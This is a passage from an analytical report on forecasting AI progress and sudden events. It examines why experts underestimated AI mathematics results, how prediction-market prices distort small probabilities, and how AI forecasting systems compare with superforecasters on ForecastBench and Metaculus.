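Many LEAP panelists relied on base rates. Mathematicians had solved one Millennium problem in 25 years, or 4% a year for the whole set. At that constant rate, the chance of another solution would be 18% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The experts' medians were 20% and 60%, so their 2030 forecast was barely higher than one that ignores AI. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the experts also allowed for the two-year wait and for solutions found without AI.

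The base rate is also less reliable than it looks. Mayland pointed out that the problems are older than the prize, averaging about a century. If we count from when mathematicians first posed them, the combined rate for the six open problems is about 0.9% a year, which gives 4% by 2030. More importantly, both rates are based on people working on problems over whole careers, whereas OpenAI had thousands of agents working on all six in the same week. That was a structural break, and past human solutions could not have shown how fast the new method would be.

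Todd draws two further explanations from his own mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last or whether AI would return to its older, slower trend. He often chose a figure halfway between the two, but progress stayed on the faster trend. As a LEAP panelist in August 2025, he forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers. Most panelists' forecasts were lower. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

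He also read a logarithmic process on a linear scale. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, though on a linear scale it looks the same as a rise from 10% to 12%. Scores can't keep doubling forever, so the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), is a better scale near the top, where it treats a rise from 90% to 95% as a substantial step. The table extends 2025's progress into 2026 on both scales. The starting score could be either 2%, the record until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, or 24%, the record afterwards.

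| Starting score for 2025 | Scale | Forecast for September 2026 | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Linear | 70% | 79% |
| 2% | Log-odds | 91% | 96% |
| 24% | Linear | 53% | 57% |
| 24% | Log-odds | 55% | 60% |

Only the log-odds line starting at 2% came close to the actual 94%. Using the wrong scale added 21 points of error if the line started at 2%, and almost none if it started at 24%. The starting point mattered more than the scale, and nobody could have known in advance which start was right. All four lines were far above the 32% in Todd's forecast, but they use scores from late 2025, which he didn't have.

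Stale forecasts explain part of the Metaculus record. Many volunteers don't revise their answers, so Mowshowitz assumes the true collective forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. Experts also seem to change their minds slowly, even on a panel that prompts them every month. The panel's rating of AI's effect on society by 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. But staleness cannot be the main cause, because the summer forecast of 5%, the later 10% and Claude's 0.05% were all fresh and all too low.

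Some forecasters were wrong about what AI could already do. In a 2025 study of biosecurity, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The specialists typically expected this around 2030, but a model had done it by early 2025. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI had this ability. Since AI already had it, the higher figure, five times the other, applied.

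The remaining possibility is bad luck. Alexander reports that some experts deny there is a problem with AI forecasts, and events given a 5% chance do sometimes happen. If the forecasts of 5% and then 10% were both sound, the chance of seeing both events was one in 200. That figure exaggerates the evidence against the forecasters, because people remember the two misses and forget the times when caution was right. The direction of the errors is harder to attribute to luck. Forecasters who use all the available information should be too high in some years and too low in others, but Alexander says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year.

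### Forecasts that came close

Cautious forecasts were sometimes right. In the first half of 2025, people who answered the Metaculus question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, gave a 1% chance that AI would solve one before July, and it didn't. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

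One group of 421 survey respondents was, as a group, accurate in forecasting AI benchmark scores for the end of 2025, according to an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The organisers recruited mainly through an AI newsletter and posts on X. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
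|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exact, although it was twenty times the score the organisers first gave. Respondents overestimated one benchmark and clearly underestimated only Cybench. Those who expected machine superiority after 2030 were as accurate as the others. Many respondents followed AI closely, which may have helped them see that the faster trend was continuing.

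The same people did worse on quantities that benchmarks don't measure. They forecast combined annualised revenue of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but it reached $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, in line with past growth, but it grew 4.8 times from a corrected starting figure. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models to "high", but it did. They also expected about three times as much public concern about AI as opinion polls later found.

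Good forecasts of one year's scores did not guarantee good forecasts of the next year's. In May 2026, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave a 4% chance that the best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier would reach 90% by the end of the year (*What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*). They thought a score between 60% and 80% was most likely. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of that tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

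A more aggressive forecast would often have done better. Todd finds that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that their predictions for the next six months generally came true within six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that many readers considered extreme, has also held up well, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as it described. It even underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

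### A break or a trend?

Whether the proofs were discontinuities depends on the trend they are compared with. They were a sharp break in the number of Millennium problems solved. At a rate of one every 25 years, two solutions would take 50 years, but these came within eleven weeks. The record looks much smoother when measured by AI's score on hard mathematics.

AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey of AI researchers, measures jumps of this kind by the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. In a study of a few dozen technological trends, the group found ten events that each jumped more than a hundred years ahead on at least one measure. They include the first nuclear weapons, which far exceeded earlier explosives in energy per kilogram, and the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic. Such jumps are rare, and they are probably rarer among technologies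 picked at random, because the group looked partly at trends where people already suspected a jump.

By the same method, the FrontierMath score in September 2026 was less than two months ahead of the log-odds line that starts at 2%, and about three years ahead of the one that starts at 24%. Both leads are far short of AI Impacts' hundred years, and a forecaster who followed the faster trend would have been much closer than the cautious experts.

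However, a trend in test scores doesn't show when a proof will come. FrontierMath problems have known answers, and the Riemann hypothesis had none. Todd was more optimistic than most about benchmarks, but he gave a solution to a Millennium Prize problem a 7% chance by December 2027 because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. To forecast the proof from the scores, he would have needed to place an unsolved problem on the same scale of difficulty, and nobody knows how hard a problem is until someone solves it. AI can therefore improve steadily yet solve a famous problem suddenly, when it passes some unknown level of ability.

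Forecasters did better at identifying what might happen than when. By November 2025, 230 people had answered isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) on Metaculus, and they gave a 38% chance that it would. That estimate would have given a mathematics department a reason to prepare, but because the question leaves the date open, the department would not have known that it had ten months.

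## What do prediction market prices say about unlikely events?

Before the offensive that overthrew Assad, Polymarket's price for his departure was 3.5 cents, or a 3.5% chance if read as a probability. Prices work well as probabilities in the middle of the scale but poorly near zero, where contracts on sudden breaks usually trade until shortly before the event.

### From a price to a probability

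A trader who gives an event a 7% chance expects to gain by buying at 5 cents or selling at 9, so trading pushes the price towards the traders' opinions. How close it gets depends on how much each of them stakes. Under one common assumption about attitudes to risk, the price equals the traders' average belief, weighted by their money. Without that assumption, the same price can result from a wide range of average beliefs, as *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) explains using a result from the economist Charles Manski. If traders don't mind risk and stake everything they have, a price of p is consistent with any average belief from p² to 2p − p². At a price of 3 cents, the average belief could be anywhere from 0.09% to 5.9%.

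Trading rules make small probabilities even harder to read from prices. Kalshi's prices run in whole cents from 1 to 99, so a one-in-200 event has no exact price. The percentage Kalshi displays is also the price of the last trade, not the current asking price. In May 2025, it showed 28% for high US inflation in April when buyers had to pay 32 cents. A 4-cent gap matters little there, but many unlikely events trade for less than 4 cents.

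### The cost of tying up money

Suppose an event has a one-in-200 chance of happening within a year. A "no" share, which pays a dollar at the end of the year if the event doesn't happen, is then worth 99.5 cents on average. At a price of 98 cents, its expected return is about 1.5%. If a safe bond pays 4%, a trader who knows the true chance will buy the bond instead. "No" becomes the better investment only below 99.5/1.04 = 95.7 cents, when "yes" costs more than 4.3 cents. The "yes" price can therefore stay at 3 or 4 cents even if every well-informed trader knows it should be half a cent.

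The table gives the highest "yes" price that a trader with a 4% alternative has no reason to correct.

| Time until payout | True chance 0.5% | True chance 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.8 cents | 5.3 cents |
| 1 year | 4.3 cents | 8.7 cents |
| 3 years | 11.5 cents | 15.5 cents |
| 5 years | 18.2 cents | 21.9 cents |

Readers can still tell the two risks apart from a one-month price, but a tenfold difference in risk may change a five-year price by only a fifth.

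Polymarket ran a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, and "no" traded at about 96 cents for months, according to *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026). Taken literally, that price implies a 4% chance of the Second Coming, slightly more than the market gave Assad's fall before the offensive. But the Assad contract had only about five weeks to run, so a 4% annual yield on money tied up in it accounts for only about 0.4 of its 3.5 cents.

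Gebele and Matthes treat a price as the probability multiplied by a discount factor that falls as the time to payout grows. They estimated this factor from Polymarket contracts in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week. Traders required an average return of 3% to 7% a year, depending on the method. Correcting for this discount removed 48% to 88% of the extra underpricing of near-certain outcomes at longer horizons. The study left out markets in which the price later reversed sharply, which suits an estimate of discounting but makes near-certainties look safer than they were.

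Both platforms now pay interest on open positions. Kalshi has offered a variable 3.5%, and Polymarket pays 4% in certain markets "to keep long-term pricing accurate". On a contract a year from payout, 3.5% interest lowers the highest "yes" price that traders have no incentive to correct from 4.3 cents to about 1 cent. Neither policy is old enough to test properly on long contracts, so Maresca (*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, 2026) simulated markets with language models as traders. Moving the payout from four days to two years away distorted prices by 0.72 percentage points, whereas an earlier study of 1,787 markets on Intrade, a defunct exchange, found 4.7 to 10.9 points. In the simulation, interest restored about 83% of the lost accuracy and raised the share of wealth that traders committed from 17% to 62%. Language models may trade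 more rationally than people, so the distortion in real markets is probably larger.

### Why long shots cost too much

Bets on unlikely outcomes tend to earn lower returns than bets on likely ones, even when the payout is days away, a pattern economists call the favourite–longshot bias. Bürgi and colleagues studied it using 313,972 prices from 46,282 Kalshi contracts, covering 2021 to April 2025 and taken no more than ten days before each market closed. Higher prices went with more likely events. Their fitted line implies that events priced at 5 cents happened about 3.4% of the time, those at 50 cents 50%, and those at 95 cents 96.5%. But a small error is a large fraction of a low price, and buyers of contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average. Contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit.

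The cost of tying up capital can't explain these losses, because ten days of interest at 4% comes to about a tenth of a cent per dollar. Bürgi and colleagues could reproduce the pattern only by assuming that traders misjudge probabilities. In their preferred model, the average belief lies 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%. A 30% chance then looks like 32%, a 1% chance like 5.4%, and a 0.1% chance like 4.6%. A bias that barely changes the first estimate makes two risks that differ tenfold look almost the same. The researchers fitted the model to price bands ten cents wide, so it is only a rough guide for the least likely events.

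In the largest study of Polymarket, *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) used 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts from November 2022 to March 2026. They calculated what each purchase would have earned, before fees, if the buyer had held it until the market resolved. The result depends on what they averaged these returns over.

| Polymarket purchases | Return below 10 cents | 95% interval | Return at 90 cents or more |
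|---|---|---|---|
| All topics, each contract counts equally | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.28% |
| All topics, each event counts equally | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.39% |
| All topics, each dollar counts equally | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | +0.83% |
| Politics, each dollar counts equally | −46.2% | −68.3% to −24.0% | +1.42% |
| Sports, each dollar counts equally | +18.1% | −74.7% to +110.9% | +0.14% |

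An "event" here is a heading, such as a presidential election, that may contain a separate contract for each candidate. Long shots did worse in events with many contracts, so their average return changes sign when each event counts once. The interval for the return on all dollars includes zero despite 100 million purchases at low prices, because the money was concentrated in a limited number of events. In politics, the category closest to most sudden breaks, long shots paid out only about half as often as their prices implied.

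Other explanations for the bias include a taste for big payoffs, inexperience and rules that make it expensive to bet against an outcome. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found losses on long shots at every level of experience. The 10% of accounts most prone to buying long shots lost 22% on them, compared with 20% for everyone else, so the losses don't come from a small group of especially bad gamblers. Losses were also larger in events where traders needed less cash to bet against several outcomes, the opposite of what we would expect if the cost of those bets caused the bias. Gebele and Matthes found that the same lower cash requirement brings the prices of near-certain outcomes closer to a dollar. Both findings can be true because events with the lower requirement differ from others in topic and in the kind of trader they attract.

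Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, finds from 41.6 million Kalshi trades that traders bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly settle "no". A bet on a sudden break is usually a cheap "yes", so this habit and overbetting on cheap contracts both raise its price.

Professional investors could in principle remove the bias, but the profits are small. The median Kalshi contract in the study by Bürgi and colleagues attracted $8,982 in total. Traders who posted offers and bought at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 33%.

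### What markets add before a break

Markets update quickly because anyone with news can profit by trading on it before others do. City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* reports a study of company earnings in which prediction markets were right about 78% of outcomes one day ahead, compared with 62% for Wall Street analysts. Analysts revise their forecasts less often, which probably explains part of the gap.

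The Jerusalem Post reports that the same researchers examined 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and found that about 3% of traders were responsible for most of the movement of prices to the right level. Prices can therefore reflect private knowledge that only a few people have. Bartlett finds that informed trades move prices more in markets about a single named subject than in broad ones. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, August 2026) described bets by insiders as broadcasting military plans. The signal can still be too weak to notice, as it was when the alleged insider bought contracts on Maduro's exit. Some breaks also have no insiders. For example, nobody knew in advance that Assad's army would dissolve in 11 days.

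### What prices leave out

People can trade only on questions that have been listed, and exchanges list what people want to bet on. *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) reports that monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $26 billion in May 2026 to $53 billion in July, mostly because of sports. The Pew Research Center found that politics made up 4% of Kalshi's volume and 32% of Polymarket's up to April. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data has seven named categories (sports, crypto, finance, politics, tech, culture and weather), and none is for disease.

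About $68 billion of Kalshi's roughly $142 billion in volume in the third quarter of 2026 involved parlays, which pay only if several events all happen (Gouker, 2026, *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings*). Parlays are the closest prediction markets come to pricing a scenario with several steps. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) found that Kalshi's sports parlays cost more than the prices of their parts justify, and that the markup grows with the number of parts.

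Markets on long-range questions work less well because they tie up traders' money and attract few traders. Bürgi and colleagues had only a closing-day price for about two-fifths of the contracts in the Kalshi study. Trading on politics can also be thin. Polymarket users who mainly bet on politics made a median of 13 trades in six weeks, compared with 69 for sports bettors, according to Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user*.

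Some events also change the value of the money. Suppose a trader gives an event probability q and expects a dollar to be worth v of today's dollars to them if it happens. Buying at price p breaks even when q × v × (1 − p) = (1 − q) × p, which gives

p = qv/(qv + 1 − q).

A trader who sees a 10% chance of a nuclear war that would cut a dollar's buying power to a tenth will pay only 1.1 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the war happens. For an equally likely recession in which a spare dollar is worth 1.5 times as much, the trader will pay 14.3 cents. The price of the nuclear war contract would be even lower if the trader doubted that the exchange would survive to pay. Prices can therefore be far too low for the worst catastrophes, even though long shots in general are too expensive.

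### Calibration on average

Defenders of prediction markets answer that prices are calibrated on average, and the Kalshi results partly support them. But that average can hide errors on political contracts, which are only 4.2% of the Polymarket contracts that anyone bought below 10 cents. If every contract in that group cost 2 cents, and 6% of the political ones and 2% of the rest came true, 2.2% would come true overall. A calibration chart would look almost perfect, even though the market had understated the chance of the political events threefold.

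Political markets price long shots too high, not too low. This is evidence against the idea that traders routinely neglect political surprises, and a reason not to treat the 3.5% price for Assad as an obvious underestimate. But it is weak evidence about sudden breaks, because the long shots also include minor candidates with no chance of winning an election.

A better test would choose a list of contracts on coups, wars and falling governments in advance, then count how often contracts at each price paid out. A few hundred independent cases would be enough to show that contracts priced at 3 cents pay out 6% of the time. But independent cases are hard to find. For example, the contracts on Khamenei's exit, an American strike and the fall of Iran's government all depended on the same war.

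### AI traders

Language models already trade in these markets. *Prediction Arena* (2026) gave several of them real money to trade on Kalshi and Polymarket. Their share of all trading is unclear because public records identify accounts, not what makes the decisions. Chepkova (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground*, reports that many of Polymarket's most profitable accounts look automated. Most of these programs may exploit price gaps faster than people can, without forecasting anything. ChainCatcher notes that one count of bots includes people's money routed through automated tools.

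AI traders could add independent information to prices if they read sources that other traders ignore, such as local news in languages few of them know. They could also make traders' errors more correlated if many accounts ask the same few models the same question. The second outcome seems more likely, since a few companies supply the leading models. A thousand traders whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 would provide about as much information as two independent traders, by the same correction that reduces 62 linked recessions to about two separate ones. Some AI forecasters also copy market prices, and if traders then act on those forecasts, agreement between forecasts and prices is not evidence that either is right.

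Better forecasts would not remove the cost of tying up money in a market either, since an AI trader's owner can also buy bonds. In Maresca's two-year markets that paid no interest, the simulated traders kept 83% of their wealth elsewhere.

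## Have AI forecasters caught up with people, and on which questions?

The best evidence on how AI forecasters compare with people comes from forecasting contests rather than trading records. By late 2026, the leading AI systems were about level with top human forecasters in the two main contests, but few questions in either contest concern sudden breaks.

### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a "scaffold", a program that takes the model through a long research process, as Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. One Metaculus question in early 2026 asked whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. The system built by the company Cassi AI, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes, would handle it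 roughly like this:

1. The system splits the question into smaller ones, such as whether OpenAI has hired banks, and writes search queries for them.
2. It collects recent documents.
3. It discards documents that are irrelevant or out of date.
4. Several models read the remaining documents, and each gives a probability with reasons.
5. Another model reads the reasons and produces the final probability.

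Other builders take the median of several models' answers. Adding more forecasters helps only if they are good. In Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, a team of the ten best AI forecasters nearly matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 did far worse.

Metaculus also runs simple bots of its own to compare language models. Each bot searches the news, answers a standard prompt five times and combines the answers. In the prompt, Metaculus tells the model to describe the outcome "if nothing changed", a scenario that leads to "no" and one that leads to "yes", and then advises it to give extra weight to the status quo. This advice suits Metaculus, where about 70% of yes/no questions resolve "no", but it also makes the bots slower to forecast a break.

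Speed is the main advantage of these systems. De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a model can do research in half an hour that would take a person a week. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of the 500 questions in each round are dataset questions, which software generates from public series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of conflict events. The other half are market questions, taken from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

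ForecastBench reports accuracy as an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), so a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always says 50% scores 50. The table gives the scores that Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, with approximate Brier scores calculated from them.

| Forecaster | Index | Approximate Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
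| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Language models without special tuning | Just over 61 | 0.15 |
| Always 50% | 50 | 0.25 |

In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For each system, it calculated how often a gap as large as the observed one would arise by chance if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The result was 41% for Cassi's system, 15% and 16% for two from xAI, and 14% for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to show a difference in accuracy, but they don't prove equality either.

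AI systems had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. Seventeen entries ranked above them by July on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only those questions. Software can easily look up a long data series and calculate a base rate, which helps on this type of question. The institute gives more weight to market questions, which often need judgement about one-off events. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

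The evidence for that lead is thin. The human forecasts come from 39 superforecasters who forecast once, on 21 July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. AI systems now answer different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, a lead of 0.0173. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that Cassi led the market by 0.0220 on the questions it answered. The two leads differ by about 0.005, and the 95% interval around each extends about 0.017 either way.

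The adjustment assumes that a given lead over the market is equally hard to achieve on both sets of questions. Dominus checked whether the market was more uncertain on one set than the other, and correcting for this changed the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006. The published index is less stable because ForecastBench adds the market's average score on the current questions when calculating it. The superforecasters' index on market questions therefore fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, even though none of their forecasts had changed.

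The institute says the comparison becomes less reliable over time and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026, and Harford wrote that the new human forecasts were still being gathered.

### Metaculus's professionals

Each season, Metaculus has ten Pro Forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answer a random sample of the bots' questions. The Pros have three days for each question and can read and discuss each other's forecasts, which the bots can't see. Metaculus then picks the ten bots with the best scores on other questions, combines their forecasts, and compares the result with the Pros' combined forecast.

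The score for each yes/no question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the Pro team gave to the actual outcome. Negative scores mean the Pros did better. A score of −20 means the bots' probability for the actual outcome was typically 18% lower than the Pros' (for example, 41% instead of 50%). The figures come from Metaculus's report on spring 2026 and from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

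| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Includes 0 (p = 0.935) |

The bots caught up between mid-2025 and early 2026. The change from spring to summer 2026 is too small to be meaningful. Four of the ten individual Pros still beat every bot in the summer.

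In spring, the bots scored better than the Pros on numeric questions (+3.47) and worse on yes/no (−2.51) and multiple-choice (−5.02) questions, though there were only 99 questions in all. The Pros scored better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by wider margins. That could happen if the Pros were more confident than the bots, because they would gain a little each time the expected outcome occurred and lose more when it didn't.

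In August 2026 bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. These rankings need more caution because many people answer only a few questions, which makes a high rank easier to reach. Metaculus reports that in the spring Cup, one of its simple bots ranked 33rd of 1,130 people, but also 33rd of the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

### Good Judgment's objections

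Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has a commercial interest in the result, objects in *Not So Fast* that the ForecastBench comparison uses a human baseline frozen in 2024, and that the forecasters in that baseline worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and the Good Judgment Project's experiments found that teams beat individuals.

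Good Judgment also argues that looking up data can settle many of the market questions. Its examples, taken from the institute's footnotes, are whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* summarises a LEAP survey in which some superforecasters made similar points. The superforecasters' median forecast was that AI would beat the superforecaster baseline by 2028, but many thought this would show little about geopolitical judgement, where data are sparse. One noted that with enough entries, some system would eventually beat the baseline by luck.

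Metaculus's contest largely answers the objections about the old baseline and about working alone. *Not So Fast* cites Metaculus's Pros as beating the bots by a large margin, which was true in the 2025 seasons. But the gap was close to zero in both the spring result, which Wilson (2026) published in September as *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, and the summer result. The objection about question types still stands, because Metaculus's questions resolve within months and many concern company figures or official statistics. The contest also doesn't test how well people revise a forecast over several weeks, since each question closes after three days.

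### Copying the market

ForecastBench's market questions include the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. The institute found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it was shown, and Good Judgment complains that nobody has checked whether the top systems do more than repeat the market.

Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price on the day forecasts were due. After correcting for running so many tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Without the correction, two entries were significantly better, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). But about 90 entries might have been neither better nor worse than the market, and luck alone would make about two of them look significantly better.

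Dominus reports the two results anyway, because others had already singled out both forecasters. That defence is reasonable for the superforecasters, who took part once, but weaker for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for its high score on much of the same data.

The test is also harder than it looks, because the older price in the prompt was less accurate than the price on the due date. Copying the older price would score 70.9 on the market index. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, but about three-quarters of the leaderboard entries scored no higher than 70.9.

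Weaker systems forecast much better when the prompt includes the price. On the same questions, the institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored higher still by copying the price exactly.

A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove that a system copied it. Half of the market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, and any sensible forecaster will usually land nearby. The superforecasters also had the price, and one wrote that it seemed "about right". But a system that relies on the market will repeat the market's mistakes. On 29 November 2024, it would have given Assad's departure a chance of about 5%.

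### The Federal Reserve

The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The test was retrospective, with controls to stop the AI from using later information. Harford, a columnist at the paper, says the AI did no better or worse than the market.

According to Good Judgment's account of the test, the system cited futures prices and Polymarket a week before the September 2025 meeting, and its explanation for the April 2026 meeting described relying heavily on market-based trackers. The paper concluded that the AI could not yet identify where the market was wrong. Good Judgment reports that superforecasters did beat the market. Before the September 2025 rate cut, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was briefly below 90%.

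The Fed makes about eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen, and most were easy to anticipate. Raising a forecast from 92% to 100% improves the log score by only 0.08 if the forecast is right and brings an infinite penalty if it is wrong. Good Judgment also praises superforecasters for barely changing their forecasts when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 and futures traders wrongly decided that the Fed would stop raising rates. Steadiness helped then because the news was a false alarm, but it hurt in early 2020, when superforecasters were slow to revise their 3% forecast for COVID-19 cases despite signs of a real break.

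### Accuracy by topic

An average score can also hide large differences between topics. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 150 yes/no questions from prediction markets in 2025, 25 on each of six topics. The models answered first from memory and then with up to ten news extracts. The table averages the four models' published results.

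| Topic | Correct without news | Correct with news |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |

These models are older than those in the 2026 contests, and one question changes a single model's score on a topic by four points, so the smaller differences mean little. The high score for geopolitics may not reflect much insight, since many such questions are about whether something dramatic will happen by a certain date, and it usually doesn't. The Brier scores are hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitical questions but scored 0.40, worse than always saying 50%, probably because it sometimes gave its confidence in a "no" and the scoring treated that number as the chance of a "yes".

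News sometimes led the models to predict a break that didn't happen. Without news, one model correctly predicted that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. When given headlines that such a rise was likely, it wrongly predicted that they would.

### Conditional questions

Planners often need to know what would follow from a break, such as how many refugees would arrive if a government fell. Forecasts of what will happen if another event occurs are called conditional forecasts. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Several forecasting companies now offer conditional forecasts, but experts told Alexander that AI was probably still worse at them than top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new benchmark.

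Conditional forecasts about rare events are hard to check, because a question can be scored only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 3% chance, it takes about 2,700 questions to get 80 that can be scored.

The institute is therefore also testing AI on Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again many times to measure what the change caused. They still have to assume that the drop in skill from ordinary to conditional questions is similar in the game and in the real world.

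### What parity implies for rare breaks

Neither contest reports how many of its questions concern a large departure from the status quo, but the share can be roughly estimated. On ForecastBench, about 125 of the 500 questions in each round have a market price within five points of 0% or 100%. If the unlikely outcome happens in 2% of those cases, each round contains two or three surprises, or 0.5% of all questions. Dataset questions add a few more, such as a crash in a share price, so a reasonable guess is that about 1% of all questions end in a surprise.

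The comparison with people contains even fewer surprises. Of the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions, fewer than half had a near-certain price. Even if 28 did, there would be a 57% chance that none ended in a surprise. So the comparison between their market score and Cassi's is based almost entirely on other kinds of question.

Metaculus's questions are more open. About 56% of those in spring 2026 were yes/no questions, and a third of these resolved "yes", so events that happened made up about 18% of all questions. Many of those events were not breaks, and probably a few per cent of the questions were about a large departure from trend. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the Pros' Brier score 0.13 below the score for always answering 50%, which makes it about 0.12. A calibrated forecaster would get that score by giving every question a 14% or 86% chance.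 The contest therefore mostly tests forecasts in the middle of the probability range, as the tournaments that identified the superforecasters did.

In such a contest, the bots could underestimate the chance of every break by a factor of three and still appear level with the Pros. Suppose that five of 99 questions concern possible breaks, each with a true chance of 10%. The Pros forecast 10%, the bots forecast 3%, and the two teams agree on everything else. When a break happens, the bots lose 120 points on that question, and when it doesn't they gain 7.5. On average they lose 5.3 points on each of the five questions, or 0.27 a question over the whole contest. That is almost exactly the summer gap, which was far from statistically significant.

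Average accuracy is some evidence of whether a system can anticipate breaks. A system with a good average can find relevant news, read a question's terms correctly and avoid wild overconfidence, and forecasters need those skills to notice that a risk has risen. But a good average doesn't show whether an event given a 3% chance has a 3% chance, and people and AI may score equally because they make the same mistakes, as they did on the Millennium problems.

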